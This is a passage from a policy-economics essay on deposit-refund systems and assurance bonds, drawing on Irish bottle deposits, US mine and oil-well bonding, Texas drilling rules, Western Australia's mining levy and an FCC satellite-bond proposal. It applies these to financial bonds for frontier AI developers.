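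The Irish Times' *Why it matters what Re-turn pays executives and directors* (2026) describes Re-turn as "set up and controlled by the drinks and packaging industry". At the end of 2024, eight of its twelve directors came from producers and retailers, including Coca-Cola's Irish bottler, Heineken, Diageo and Tesco. Re-turn is a not-for-profit company, so producers cannot take unclaimed deposits as dividends, but they still benefit because unclaimed deposits reduce the fees they pay.

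Unclaimed deposits have become a political issue in Ireland. A member of parliament from Mayo called the money "essentially a tax", according to the Connaught Telegraph's *Mayo TDs clash over deposit return scheme as €66m. unclaimed* (2025). The minister, Alan Dillon, replied that unredeemed deposits were a normal feature of such schemes and would fall as the return rate approached 90%. Customers can avoid this charge, unlike most taxes, by returning their containers, but those who cannot easily get to a machine pay it on every drink.

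The most direct evidence of a conflict concerns the handling fee. Mc Donagh reports in *Re-turn declines to increase handling fee for retailers despite scheme costing them* that Re-turn kept the fee at 2.2c for machine returns although shops complained that they were losing money. An extra cent per return would have cost about €14 million in 2025, less than a quarter of that year's unredeemed deposits. A machine costs around €15,000 a year to run, according to the Convenience Stores and Newsagents Association, so a shop would need about 680,000 returns a year to cover that from the fee.

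Re-turn has a reasonable defence. It commissioned an outside review of the fee, and the accounting firm EY validated the findings. It also introduced a payment of €2,000 per site for medium-sized return points, and smaller ones can already get grants. A permanent fee increase would be hard to sustain if the surplus is about to disappear. The association's estimate also comes from a survey of its own members, who want more money.

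Re-turn also shows little sign of having tried to hold returns down. It spent €4.6 million on marketing and public awareness in 2024. The number of machines has grown from 2,558 at the end of that year to around 2,850, and the return rate has risen by more than ten percentage points. Re-turn does have a conflict of interest, but other pressures seem to have outweighed it so far.

One of those pressures is the return target. The Irish government requires a rate of 77% in 2025 and 90% by 2029. In the Irish parliament's record (Oireachtas, 2024), the minister of the day describes formal monitoring of whether Re-turn complies with the terms of its approval. As a last resort, the government could withdraw the approval, which runs for ten years from July 2022, but nobody else applied for it, so a replacement might be hard to find. Once Re-turn reached 90%, it would also have no legal reason to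 collect more containers, and it would still lose about 17c on each extra one.

Not-for-profit status is a weaker safeguard. It keeps shareholders from taking the surplus, but it does not stop the operator from using it to lower producer fees or pay its managers well. Five senior managers at Re-turn received a combined €1.1 million in 2024, which critics in parliament have contrasted with the finances of small shops.

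A third safeguard is ring-fencing, which means setting money aside for a fixed purpose. Re-turn's approval requires it to build up a contingency reserve of €27.5 million, which only the company and the environment department can access. The company paid nothing into the reserve in 2024 and planned to pay in half the total in 2025. The reserve protects the scheme against a bad year, but only part of the unclaimed money goes into it, and producers still benefit from the rest.

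Michigan's law goes further by taking all the unclaimed money away from the drinks companies. The state now gains instead of the companies when a customer throws a bottle away, and it also sets the deposit. If Michigan raised the deposit enough to bring the refund rate back to its 2019 level, and sales stayed the same, the cleanup fund would get about $32 million a year for every 10 cents of deposit, instead of $86 million. Even if the deposit doubled to 20 cents, the fund would get less than it does now, and lawmakers would have to find the difference elsewhere or clean up fewer sites.

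## Why a refundable charge can reduce harm

Michigan and Ireland have both found unclaimed deposits an erratic source of money, but economists who favour deposits usually want them to give people a reason to avoid harm even when no official would catch them. *Deposit-refund systems* (Bohm, 1981) applied the idea to environmental, conservation and consumer policy. *Deposit-Refund Systems in Practice and Theory* (Walls, 2011) describes a deposit as a tax on buying a product combined with a rebate for returning it. This combination may control pollution in much the same way as a Pigovian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others.

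### A deposit as a tax on dumping

Suppose a bottle dropped in a park does 25p of harm to other people, mostly in cleaning costs. A returned bottle does 5p of harm, because somebody has to handle it. Officials could charge people 25p for dropping a bottle only if they saw them do it. Fullerton and Kinnaman (1993), in *Garbage, Recycling, and Illicit Burning or Dumping*, point out that burning and dumping happen outside any market, so a government cannot tax them directly.

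Taxing something easier to observe than the harm itself can backfire. If a council charges for every bag of rubbish it collects, some households will burn or dump their rubbish to avoid paying. Fullerton and Kinnaman show that the best collection fee can then be negative, meaning the council should pay people to put their rubbish out.

A deposit avoids these problems because the scheme operator only has to observe sales and returns. In *Policies to Encourage Recycling and "Design for Environment"*, Calcott and Walls therefore treat a plain disposal charge as the obvious remedy unless illegal dumping is a concern, in which case a deposit is the alternative.

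To find the right refund, let k be what it costs a customer, in time and trouble, to return the bottle. The customer returns it if k is less than the refund. For everyone taken together, returning it is worthwhile if k plus 5p is less than 25p, or in other words if k is less than 20p. The customer's choice matches this if the refund is 20p:

Refund = harm from dumping − harm from proper disposal

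If the refund is 10p, a customer who would have to go to 15p worth of trouble to return the bottle drops it instead, which does 20p of extra harm. A refund of 40p would lead some customers to go to 30p worth of trouble to prevent 20p of harm.

The charge at sale can be larger than the refund. In this example, a customer who drops the bottle as litter should pay 25p in all and one who returns it should pay 5p, so the ideal charge is 25p with 20p refunded. The operator keeps 5p per returned bottle and can spend it on handling. The UK scheme, by contrast, will refund the whole deposit.

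A charge with no refund would raise the price of drinks and reduce sales, but it would not affect what people do with the empties. Paying people to return bottles without first charging them would bring bottles back, but it would also make drinks cheaper, so people would buy more. *The Cost of Reducing Municipal Solid Waste*, by Palmer, Sigman and Walls, compares both policies with a deposit, which combines the two, in a model built on 1990 prices and quantities. Walls reports that the deposit does better than either policy alone, both in theoretical models and in models fitted to American waste data.

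Actual schemes fall short of the ideal. *On the Economics of Bottle Deposits* (2004) points out that in a competitive market the proceeds from deposits tend to lower the price of drinks. Irish producers, for example, pay lower fees because of unclaimed deposits. If they pass the saving on, the deposits forfeited by people who litter help make everyone's drinks cheaper, and sales will be higher than they should be.

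### Charging everyone and refunding the careful

Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, extend the method to any kind of waste, including smoke and liquids. Take a factory that makes goods from clean inputs, such as labour and machinery, and from emissions that nobody can measure. The government would like to charge t for each unit of emissions. It cannot, but it can see from invoices what the factory buys and sells, so it taxes output and subsidises clean inputs:

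Tax per unit of output = t / q_d

Subsidy per unit of clean input = t × q_c / q_d

Here q_d is the extra output from one more unit of emissions, and q_c is the extra output from one more unit of clean input.

Suppose a unit of emissions does $10 of harm and adds two units of output, while a unit of clean input adds four. The government then sets a tax of $5 per unit of output and a subsidy of $20 per unit of clean input. If the factory emits one more unit, it sells two more units of output and pays $10 more in tax, which equals the harm. If it uses one more unit of clean input, it pays $20 more in tax and gets $20 back. The factory is therefore charged for its emissions without anyone measuring them. But the government has to know how the factory's output depends on its inputs, which is hard to know in a new industry.

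The government's net revenue is exactly what a direct tax on emissions would have raised. If the factory stops polluting, the subsidies use up everything that the output tax brings in. A deposit that works like a tax on harm therefore raises net revenue only from harm that people still do. That, rather than the design of the Irish or British schemes, is why a successful deposit raises little money.

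Fullerton and Wolverton find that a government short of money should set the deposit lower than the harm, because other taxes already discourage people from buying things, including things that pollute. In their model, the deposit equals the harm divided by the marginal cost of funds, which is what it costs the economy to raise one more pound in tax. If that cost is £1.25, harm worth 20p justifies a deposit of about 16p. By this argument, a government that needs money for AI monitoring should not raise it by inflating a refundable bond.

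The method also has practical problems. Officials have to identify all the clean inputs, and a generous rebate may tempt people to claim it with stolen waste. For an AI developer, the clean inputs might include safety testing and staff who watch for misuse. But invoices for careless and thorough tests look much alike, so a rebate on safety spending could reward companies for spending that doesn't make their models safer.

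Some industries emit several pollutants in varying amounts. Fullerton and Wolverton suggest charging for all emissions as if they were the most harmful pollutant, then refunding part of the charge for the less harmful ones. An assurance bond works similarly for harm that has not happened yet.

### Bonds for harm that nobody can estimate

A new activity has no accident record. *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (Perrings, 1989) is about surprises like thalidomide, a drug that turned out to cause severe birth defects. A company has little reason to look for such effects before launch, because what it finds could be expensive.

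Perrings builds on a proposal from the early 1970s to charge the users of a material for the harm it would do if "returned to the environment in the most harmful way possible", with a refund for safer disposal. The assurance bond extends this to activities whose worst effects are a matter of conjecture. For the familiar aspects of an activity, the company posts a bond equal to the expected harm, the probability of each accident multiplied by its cost. For the new aspects, where nobody can work out a probability, it adds the worst loss that informed people would not find very surprising.

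For example, suppose a new chemical plant has a 2% chance of a familiar kind of spill that would cost $500 million, and its untried process could credibly do $990 million of harm. The bond would be $10 million for the spill plus $990 million for the process. The second figure depends on what people find believable, which can change even if the actual risk doesn't. Perrings notes that the Chernobyl disaster may not have changed the probability of a meltdown at similar plants, but it made one much more believable.

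The authority revises the bond as new evidence appears. Suppose the plant would earn $40 million a year and the authority keeps the interest on the bond, at 5%. A $1 billion bond then costs the company $50 million a year in lost interest, so the plant isn't worth building. If research shows that the worst credible harm is only $600 million, the authority lowers the bond to that amount, the annual cost falls to $30 million, and the company can go ahead. A profit-seeking company would keep paying for research until an extra dollar spent on it saved less than a dollar in bond costs.

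The bond puts the burden of proof on the company. Under ordinary regulation, a company can often carry on until the authorities show that its product is harmful, so it benefits from their uncertainty. An assurance bond makes that uncertainty cost the company money every year. Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, hoped this would reduce the legal confrontation and obfuscation they saw in existing regulation. Cornwell and Costanza (1994), who studied the idea with a computer game, argued that pollution taxes and tradable permits do not deal with the large uncertainty in most environmental problems.

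Perrings acknowledges a weakness in this scheme, which is that research a company pays for will tend to understate the harm. That tendency will be stronger if a reassuring result is worth $20 million a year. Perrings would have the authority spend the interest on its own research. In the earlier example of ten AI developers with $1 billion in bonds, interest at 3% would come to $30 million a year, enough to fund the monitoring team. But the developers would never get that interest back, so they would be paying a levy through the bond.

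Ferreira, Suslick and colleagues (2004), in *A decision model for financial assurance instruments in the upstream petroleum sector*, think bonds work best for the cost of closing an oil site, which engineers can usually estimate in advance. They would use bonds for accidents only if the probabilities are known and the damage would not be catastrophic or irreversible, which excludes almost exactly the cases where Perrings recommends a bond.

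The disagreement is partly about what the bond is for. Ferreira and colleagues want it to raise enough money to do a job. If the bond is too small, the public may have to pay the rest, and if it is too large, companies may drop good projects or move abroad. An assurance bond, by contrast, is useful largely because it makes the company investigate its own product before any accident. It could do this even if it fell far short of the cost of a catastrophe. A bond against catastrophic AI accidents would have to be judged mainly by how well it does this, since nobody can estimate the cost of repair with any confidence.

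### How much a bond changes spending on safety

A simple model shows how a bond might affect a company's spending on precautions. Suppose an accident would do $1,000 million of harm, and the company spends x million dollars on preventing it. The probability of an accident is:

p(x) = 0.1 × exp(−x/20)

With no precautions the probability is 10%, and each further $20 million of spending cuts it by about 63%. Let L be the most that the company can lose, in millions of dollars. A company that cares only about money will choose x to minimise its total expected cost, x + p(x) × L. It keeps spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar, which happens at:

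x = 20 × ln(L/200)

If L is below 200, even the first dollar of precaution saves less than a dollar, so the company spends nothing.

| Most the company can lose | Spending on precaution | Probability of an accident | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150m | $0 | 10% | $100m | $100m |
| $300m | $8m | 6.7% | $67m | $75m |
| $600m | $22m | 3.3% | $33m | $55m |
| $1,000m | $32m | 2% | $20m | $52m |

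A company with $300 million in reachable assets spends $8 million on precautions. If a bond makes the full $1,000 million reachable, the company spends $32 million and the probability of an accident falls from 6.7% to 2%. Precautions and expected harm together then cost society about $23 million less. The company is about $24 million worse off, so it would not volunteer for the bond.

A bond doesn't have to cover all the harm to be useful. Raising the reachable amount from $300 million to $600 million achieves about 86% of the total gain. This is encouraging for AI, where a bond equal to the worst credible harm may be infeasible. The percentage depends on the formula for p(x), which is only an illustration.

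However, the bond strengthens the incentive only if it puts additional money at risk. If the company deposits with a regulator $300 million that creditors could already have reached, the deposit still protects victims, but in this model the incentive is unchanged because the company still has only $300 million to lose. To increase L, the shareholders or a parent company would have to put in more money.

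The model also assumes that the company knows the risk. A bond gives a company a reason to avoid a loss, but doesn't correct an underestimate of how likely that loss is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists overconfident founders and a race for market share among the forces that distort safety decisions in frontier AI. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours a carefully designed insurance mandate.) If founders believed that the risk was a tenth of its true size, they would spend nothing on precaution even with $1,000 million at stake, because they would expect the first dollar to save them only 50 cents.

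### The regulator's temptation and other limits

Labour economists have also studied bonds, such as money that a worker gives an employer and loses if caught shirking. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) draws on this research to identify three problems with environmental bonds: moral hazard, cash constraints and legal restrictions.

A government that holds a company's bond can gain by finding fault with the company, just as an employer who holds a worker's bond can gain by accusing a good worker of shirking. Govindasamy calls the government's incentive "government moral hazard" in *Environmental pollution control under alternative incentive structures*. If companies expect the government to keep the money whatever they do, the bond becomes an expensive levy that gives them no reason to be careful.

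Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, thinks there is little reason to worry that a government will wrongly keep a bond, as long as the agreement sets clear conditions in advance and independent courts can enforce them. In 1992, a Pennsylvania tribunal ruled that the state had wrongly refused to release a coal company's bond. The state had not shown that the polluted water it complained of was connected to the company's site. Boyd calls the paper a "spirited defense" of such rules, but the case supports the argument.

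The defence works less well for an assurance bond. A court can check whether a mining company has replanted a hillside much more easily than it could decide whether the worst credible harm from a new AI model has fallen from $1 billion to $600 million. The regulator would also gain from denying that the harm had fallen, particularly if interest on the bond funded its budget. One remedy is to send forfeited money and interest to a separate body, so that the officials who decide on the refund don't benefit from refusing it.

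The law may prevent a government from demanding or keeping as much as the theory recommends, but American courts have allowed quite harsh terms. Boyd describes "penal bonds", under which a company can forfeit the whole sum for a fairly small failure. A Pennsylvania court ruled in 1983 that the state did not have to prove its precise damages before keeping such a bond.

Harsh terms are simple to enforce but can lead to too much precaution. In the model above, suppose an accident would do only $400 million of harm but would cost the company its whole $1,000 million bond. The company would still spend $32 million on precaution, when about $14 million would be best. A bond that pays out only enough to cover the actual harm avoids this, but somebody has to measure the harm.

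Govindasamy adds that a bond requires the regulator to monitor each company individually. This is hard with farm pollution, where chemicals from many fields may run into the same river. It would also be hard with AI agents. In the gym incident, a regulator would have had to determine who was at fault before it could take money from anyone's bond.

A more basic problem is that a company with $300 million cannot post a $1 billion bond, and a company that could might have better uses for the money. Govindasamy considers cash constraints a major reason bonds are unattractive for farming. These constraints would matter for AI developers too, depending on how much it costs them to raise capital. The usual solution is for someone else to guarantee the bond.

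### When a surety posts the bond

A company can buy a guarantee from a surety, or a similar guarantee called a letter of credit from a bank. Boyd reports that environmental bonds typically cost 1% to 3% of their face value a year. In 1994, a company paid $25 per $1,000 for the first $100,000 of cover and lower rates, down to $7.50, for the rest. At those rates, a $4.7 million bond cost $42,750 a year, or about 0.9%.

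A surety bond lets the company keep its cash, but it may not improve the company's incentives. The company in the model has $300 million in assets. Suppose a surety guarantees a $1,000 million bond for it. After an accident, the surety pays out $1,000 million, recovers $300 million from the company and loses the other $700 million. The victims receive full compensation. But if the premium doesn't depend on how careful the company is, the company still has only $300 million to lose, so it still spends only $8 million on precaution.

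With an accident probability of 6.7%, the surety should expect to lose $47 million a year, more than the $10 million to $30 million that a premium of 1% to 3% would bring in. If the company spent $32 million on precaution, the surety's expected loss would fall to $14 million. The surety therefore has good reason to inspect the company, charge it more for being careless, demand collateral or refuse to guarantee the bond. If the surety could observe the precautions and set the premium equal to its expected loss, the company would bear the full expected cost of an accident and would choose to spend the $32 million.

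The best argument for involving a surety is that it risks its own money and doesn't have to share the founders' optimism. But according to Boyd, the price of a bond depends mainly on the risk that the company will go bankrupt, while insurers look much more closely at the risk of an accident. This makes sense when the bond guarantees a known job, such as capping a landfill, because a solvent company can do the job or pay for it. To guarantee a bond against uncertain harm from AI, a surety would have to learn to assess models, much as an insurer would.

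Sureties also turn companies away. Boyd cites a government study of hazardous waste sites in which officials knew of no financially viable facility that had failed to get cover. The companies that couldn't get it were financially weak. Excluding them is partly intended, since they are the most likely to be unable to pay for the harm they cause. But a surety that judges AI developers by their balance sheets would also reject a small company with a safe model and accept a rich company with a dangerous one.

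A guarantee can also expire. Banks usually issue letters of credit for a year at a time, so a bank could drop a developer just as evidence of harm begins to appear. Boyd explains that a well-designed letter lets the regulator draw the money if the bank does not renew and the company does not find a replacement. The bank therefore has to decide at the outset whether it will bear the risk until someone else takes over.

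A surety makes it harder for the regulator to keep money it isn't entitled to, because the regulator has to claim the money from a firm that can contest the claim. But it also removes the interest that Perrings wanted to spend on public research. With $1 billion in cash and a 3% interest rate, the regulator would have $30 million a year for research. If a surety guarantees the same $1 billion for a 3% premium, the developers still pay $30 million a year, but it goes to the surety.

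## The record of bonds on mines and oil wells

Mines and oil wells need an expensive cleanup just when they stop earning money. Governments have required refundable bonds on them for decades, so there is a long record of whether the bonds paid for the cleanup and whether they changed how companies behaved.

### A bond on a surface coal mine

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 sets the federal rules for bonds on US surface coal mines, and state agencies do most of the enforcement. A company applying for a permit submits a plan for restoring the land. The regulator estimates the cost of hiring someone else to carry out the plan, since the company may no longer exist when the work is due. Once the regulator approves the application, the company posts a bond for that amount and receives the permit.

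Suppose the estimate is $10 million. When the company has filled in the pit, reshaped the land and brought drainage under control, it can ask for up to 60% of the bond back. It has to advertise the request in a local newspaper so that neighbours can object, and an inspector visits the site. If the inspector is satisfied, the company gets up to $6 million. It can get more once plants are growing, but the regulator keeps enough to pay for replanting if they die. The company must wait at least five years after it last seeded the land, or ten in dry regions, to get the rest.

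If the company doesn't do the work, the regulator can declare the bond forfeit and use the money to hire a contractor. The company still owes any cost above the bond, but a bankrupt company is unlikely to pay it.

The staged release gives the company a reason to clean up as it goes, because it gets money back for each stage it finishes. The regulator also doesn't have to decide everything in a single inspection.

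### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

The 1977 law also lets regulators accept a company's own promise to pay, without cash or an outside guarantor. To qualify for this "self-bonding", a company must have operated continuously for at least five years and pass a financial test. One version of the test requires a net worth of at least $10 million, debts of no more than 2.5 times net worth, and enough short-term assets to cover short-term bills. Large companies passed and avoided paying a surety's premium.

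Three of the largest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Alpha had guaranteed $411 million of its own cleanup costs in Wyoming, and Arch $486 million. In the bankruptcy cases, Wyoming settled for priority claims of $61 million on Alpha and $75 million on Arch, or about 15% of the amount each had guaranteed.

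Wyoming was in a weak position because insisting on full replacement bonds might have forced the mines to close, and the state would then have had to pay for the cleanup. It avoided that bill because the mines kept running and the companies largely replaced their promises with outside guarantees as they came out of bankruptcy. If nobody had wanted the coal, the state might have had to pay.

The financial test for self-bonding relied on past accounts, and a fall in coal prices hurt all the companies at once. Self-bonding also puts no extra money at risk and sets none aside for the cleanup. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding for coal mines.

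### Old bonds on federal oil and gas wells

The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management (BLM) requires a company to post a bond before it drills on federal land. The company can buy a surety bond or put up collateral such as a certificate of deposit, Treasury securities or a bank's letter of credit. BLM returns the bond once the company has plugged its wells and restored the land, which may be decades later.

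For most of this system's history the bonds were tiny. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) gives the minimum for each type of bond and the average number of wells it covered. Dividing one by the other gives the minimum per well, both before and after BLM raised the amounts in 2024:

| What the bond covers | Average number of wells, 2018 | Minimum before 2024 | Per well | Minimum under the 2024 rule | Per well |
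|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | 10 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| All leases in one state | 49 | $25,000 | $510 | $500,000 | $10,200 |
| All leases nationwide | 374 | $150,000 | $400 | Abolished | |

Some companies had posted more than the minimum, so bonds averaged $2,122 per federal well in 2018. GAO took cleanup costs from the estimates that BLM files when an operator goes bankrupt. Plugging and restoring a well typically cost about $20,000 at the low end and about $145,000 at the high end. About 84% of the bonds that GAO could match to wells would not have covered cleanup even if every well were at the low end, and fewer than 1% would have been enough if every well were at the high end.

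The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) held $204 million in bonds for 96,199 wells. Cleaning them all up at $20,000 each would cost $1.9 billion, over nine times as much. Most companies clean up their wells, so BLM doesn't need the full $1.9 billion in advance. But it can't normally use one company's bond to clean up another's wells, and the companies that abandon their wells tend to have few other assets BLM could claim.

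A well becomes an orphan if its operator doesn't clean it up, the bond is too small and nobody else is liable. BLM's list of orphaned wells grew from 144 in 2009 to 296 in April 2019, with 89 of them added since July 2017. These figures are probably far too low. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a campaign group, cites an association of oil-producing states that counted at least 15,913 known orphaned wells on federal and tribal land at the end of 2021. New bankruptcies can't explain most of the gap between the two counts. The larger count includes tribal land and may define orphans differently, and GAO had already criticised BLM for failing to track its orphaned wells over time.

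The bonds also gave companies little reason to plug their wells. An operator with 49 wells in one state and a $25,000 bond could spend perhaps $1 million on cleaning them up or forfeit the bond. BLM keeps a statewide bond until it has approved the last site, so an operator that had plugged 48 of its 49 wells would have got none of its money back. GAO suggested that operators could have a stronger incentive if the bond grew with each new well and shrank with each one restored.

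### The 2024 increase and the 2026 proposal to reverse it

When the Bureau of Land Management (2024) raised the minimum bonds, it acknowledged that the old ones neither gave companies enough incentive to clean up nor covered the cost of doing so. The new minimums were 15 to 20 times higher, but as the table shows, for an operator with an average number of wells they still came to less per well than the cost of cleaning up a cheap one.

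Operators with existing statewide bonds originally had until June 2026 to raise them, but the Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* moved the deadline to June 2027, which was already the deadline for single-lease bonds. In June 2026, BLM's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed going back to minimums of $10,000 and $25,000. BLM also asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds. Public comments closed on 24 August, and the higher minimums stay in the regulations unless BLM issues a final rule to replace them. If it does so before June 2027, many operators will never have posted the larger bonds.

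BLM now argues that high minimum bonds tie up capital and discourage drilling. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, notes that BLM acknowledged small operators' concerns about serious financial barriers that the surety market had not removed.

BLM also says it can raise individual bonds when it reviews them. When GAO examined the system, BLM already had this power and a policy of reviewing every bond at least every five years, but 82% of bonds were still at the minimum. Its newer review policy is stricter, with standard risk scores, deadlines, and a requirement for a bond covering the full liability if more than half of an operator's wells are idle. That may work better, but officials still have to spot a failing company while it can afford a larger bond. An operator with mostly idle wells may already be unable to afford one.

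WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision Could Devastate Parts of the Rural*, a campaign group's objection, quotes BLM's own estimate. Operators would save $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year, while BLM and the public would lose $1.3 million to $3.0 million, plus some costs BLM did not estimate in dollars. If those figures are right, lower bonds save companies about five times what they cost everybody else in dollar terms.

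The estimated public loss of $1.3 million to $3.0 million a year would pay to clean up about 18 to 42 wells, at the average cost of $71,000 per well that Taxpayers for Common Sense gives. BLM was adding about 50 wells a year to its list of orphaned wells before 2019, so the estimate is roughly plausible. But the loss could be much larger if the list misses most orphaned wells, and a fall in oil prices could bankrupt many operators in the same year.

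### What a bond did to small drillers in Texas

Texas provides better evidence on whether bonds change behaviour. Until 2001, many oil and gas companies there could pay a small yearly fee instead of posting a bond. A new law then required companies to have a bond or similar guarantee, generally $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 wells, and $250,000 for 100 or more.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's administrative data to measure what happened next. Companies had to show their bond when they renewed their yearly registration, and different companies renewed in different months. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not need one yet. Both groups faced the same oil price, so a price change could not explain a difference between them.

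In a 2014 version of the study, Boomhower estimated that the rule pushed about 6% of producers out of the market immediately. Most of them were small, and they were more likely to have poor environmental records than those that stayed. Among the remaining companies, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while production by the largest 20% did not change. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater pollution, improved sharply.

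The published study found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks this production may have done society more harm than good.

The bonds were small. A company with ten wells posted $2,500 per well, not much more than the federal average that GAO considered far too low. They probably still had an effect partly because each company had to convince somebody else to guarantee it. The American Economic Association explains that insurers set the premium based on a driller's safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage. A company had to leave if nobody would guarantee it and it couldn't put up the money itself.

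This also suggests that some of the improvement came from replacing bad operators rather than reforming them. Replacement would be harder among frontier AI developers. Texas could lose 6% of its oil producers with little effect on its oil supply, because other companies could take over their wells. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and most are large companies of the kind that did not change their production in response to the Texas rule.

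The study can't show whether every exit was good, because some of the companies that left may have been careful but short of collateral. It also doesn't show that $25,000 would cover the cleanup when a company failed.

### Western Australia's pooled fund

GAO recommended that Congress consider letting BLM collect money from operators, in addition to their bonds, to clean up orphaned wells. In 2013, Western Australia introduced a yearly levy on mines that pays into a common fund, and it now rarely asks for individual bonds.

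Marsden, Short and colleagues (2024), in *Review of the Mining Rehabilitation Fund*, describe the government's reasons. It wanted to reduce the state's exposure to abandoned mines, attract mining companies by lowering their yearly costs, and raise money for old mines whose owners were long gone, which a refundable bond can't do.

For each mine, the company reports how much land it has disturbed and multiplies the area by an official cleanup rate. The rate is A$50,000 per hectare for the worst waste dumps, A$30,000 for a pit that reaches below the groundwater, and A$2,000 for land under rehabilitation. If the total is more than A$50,000, the company pays 1% of it every year. A company whose mine has 100 hectares of the worst waste dumps and a 50-hectare pit reaching below the groundwater would have an estimated liability of A$6.5 million and pay A$65,000 a year. At the 1% to 3% that Boyd found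 typical of American environmental bonds, a surety would charge A$65,000 to A$195,000 to guarantee the whole sum.

The fund held A$356.3 million in June 2025, according to the Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration's *Mining Rehabilitation Fund Yearly Report 2024–25* (2025). It spent A$25.8 million in the year to June, mostly on contractors, and has spent A$67.6 million since it began. Its current projects include Ellendale, a former diamond mine where crews are reshaping the land, and Beyondie, a potash operation whose owner forfeited its mining rights in 2024.

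The state can spend the levies only on mines whose owners paid into the fund or could have done so. It has to use the interest to pay for work on older mines and for running the fund. When interest rates fell, the fund's yearly interest dropped from A$3.1 million in 2018–19 to less than A$1 million in 2020–21, and the department had to postpone work at three groups of old mines. Perrings's idea of paying for public research with the interest on assurance bonds has the same weakness, since the research would lose funding when interest rates fell.

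The fund is also small compared with the liabilities it covers. Applying the official rates to the land that companies reported for 2022–23 gives a total liability of about A$4.4 billion. At the end of that year the fund held A$291 million, about 7% of the total. That may be enough if only a few mines fail in any year, but it would not be if a slump bankrupted many mining companies at once, as happened to the American coal companies.

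#### The incentive that the levy removed

Suppose the company in the example spends A$500,000 on rehabilitating 10 hectares of its worst waste dumps. Its estimated liability falls by A$480,000, which cuts its levy by A$4,800 a year. At that rate, the savings would take more than a century to cover the spending. If the company had posted a cash bond for the full liability, it could have got A$480,000 back once the regulator was satisfied with the work.

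The difference is smaller if a surety guarantees the bond, because the company would save only A$4,800 to A$14,400 a year in premiums. But the surety would pursue the company for anything it paid out and might refuse to cover an operator that kept putting off the work. Under the levy, the other mining companies pay for an abandoned mine. The state can still try to recover the cost from the owner, but the fund is needed mainly when the owner can't pay.

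The figures are consistent with a weaker incentive. Marsden and colleagues found that the area of disturbed land rose by 70% between 2013–14 and 2022–23, while land under rehabilitation rose by only 35%. The area under rehabilitation for every 100 hectares of disturbed land fell from about 30 hectares to about 24. A mining boom may partly explain the decline, since companies usually rehabilitate land some years after they disturb it. The figures also lack a comparison with the years when bonds were normal, so it isn't clear how much of the gap the levy caused.

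The reviewers recommended keeping the levy but using it to reward good practice. Companies that did more rehabilitation might pay 0.75% instead of 1%, and those that did too little might have to post a bond. Queensland already has a similar scheme, which charges very low-risk mines 0.5%, low-risk mines 1% and medium-risk mines 2.75%, and can demand a guarantee of the full cost from high-risk ones. Some in Western Australia's mining industry told the reviewers that a general return to bonds would be "untenable".

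### A bond for satellites

In April 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites, proposed a bond that operators would get back after disposing of their satellites safely. An operator can steer a satellite in low orbit into the atmosphere, where it burns up, or move one from a high orbit into a "graveyard" orbit further out. A dead satellite left in a busy orbit can remain a collision risk for decades, and debris from a collision can hit more satellites.

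Tracking stations can detect whether a satellite is still in orbit, so the condition for returning the bond would have been fairly easy to check, more like that for a bottle than for a mine. But if an operator had lost contact with a satellite, the FCC could not have used the forfeited bond to hire someone else to finish the job, as a mining regulator can, because there was no established service for removing dead satellites in 2020. The bond would have worked only as an incentive. Similarly, a bond on an open-weight AI model could not pay for a recall.

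Satellite companies objected to the cost of keeping a bond in place for a mission that might last 15 years or more. Universities and start-ups might not be able to afford it, and sureties had little experience with this kind of risk. Even a careful operator would lose the money if its satellite failed because of bad luck. Opponents also warned that companies might get their licences in another country.

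The FCC did not adopt the bond. In September 2022 it instead adopted a rule giving operators five years after a mission ends to get a satellite out of low orbit, down from 25. It enforces its disposal rules with penalties after a violation. In 2023 Dish Network agreed to pay $150,000 because one of its satellites had run short of fuel and ended up about 120 kilometres above its working orbit instead of the planned 300. The penalty, the FCC's first over space debris, was trivial for a company of Dish's size.

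The FCC did not object to bonds in general. Since 2003 it had required satellite companies to post them, but only to make sure they launched the satellites they had licences for.

### Recurring faults

The most common fault is that the bond is too low. Companies have to pay for a bond now and can complain to the government that demands it. The shortfall appears years later, under a different government. Flat minimums make the problem worse because they ignore how much work is needed. In 2018 a single BLM bond covered as many as 6,654 wells, which at the nationwide minimum would have been about $23 per well. The coal law bases the bond on an estimate of what an outside contractor would charge. That is a better starting point, but it needs a regulator that can make the estimate.

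Even a sensible amount becomes too small if nobody updates it. BLM's minimum bonds dated from the 1950s and 1960s. GAO calculated that if they had kept up with inflation, the statewide bond would have been about $198,000 in 2018 instead of $25,000. Wells had also become deeper, from an average of about 3,700 feet in 1950 to 6,000 feet in 2008, and deeper wells cost more to plug. One BLM office assumed a cost of $10 per foot. Western Australia had not changed its levy's original cleanup rates by the time of the 2024 review, although prices had risen by about a third. Marsden and colleagues recommended linking the rates to inflation and reviewing them regularly.

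Governments also tend to demand less financial security from large companies. American coal regulators accepted their promises to pay in place of secured bonds. BLM's nationwide bonds, which suited companies operating in several states, averaged $890 per well, compared with $2,691 for bonds on a single lease. In Western Australia, mines that operate under separate agreements with the state don't pay into the fund, and people the reviewers consulted worried that these mines posed a large and undocumented risk.

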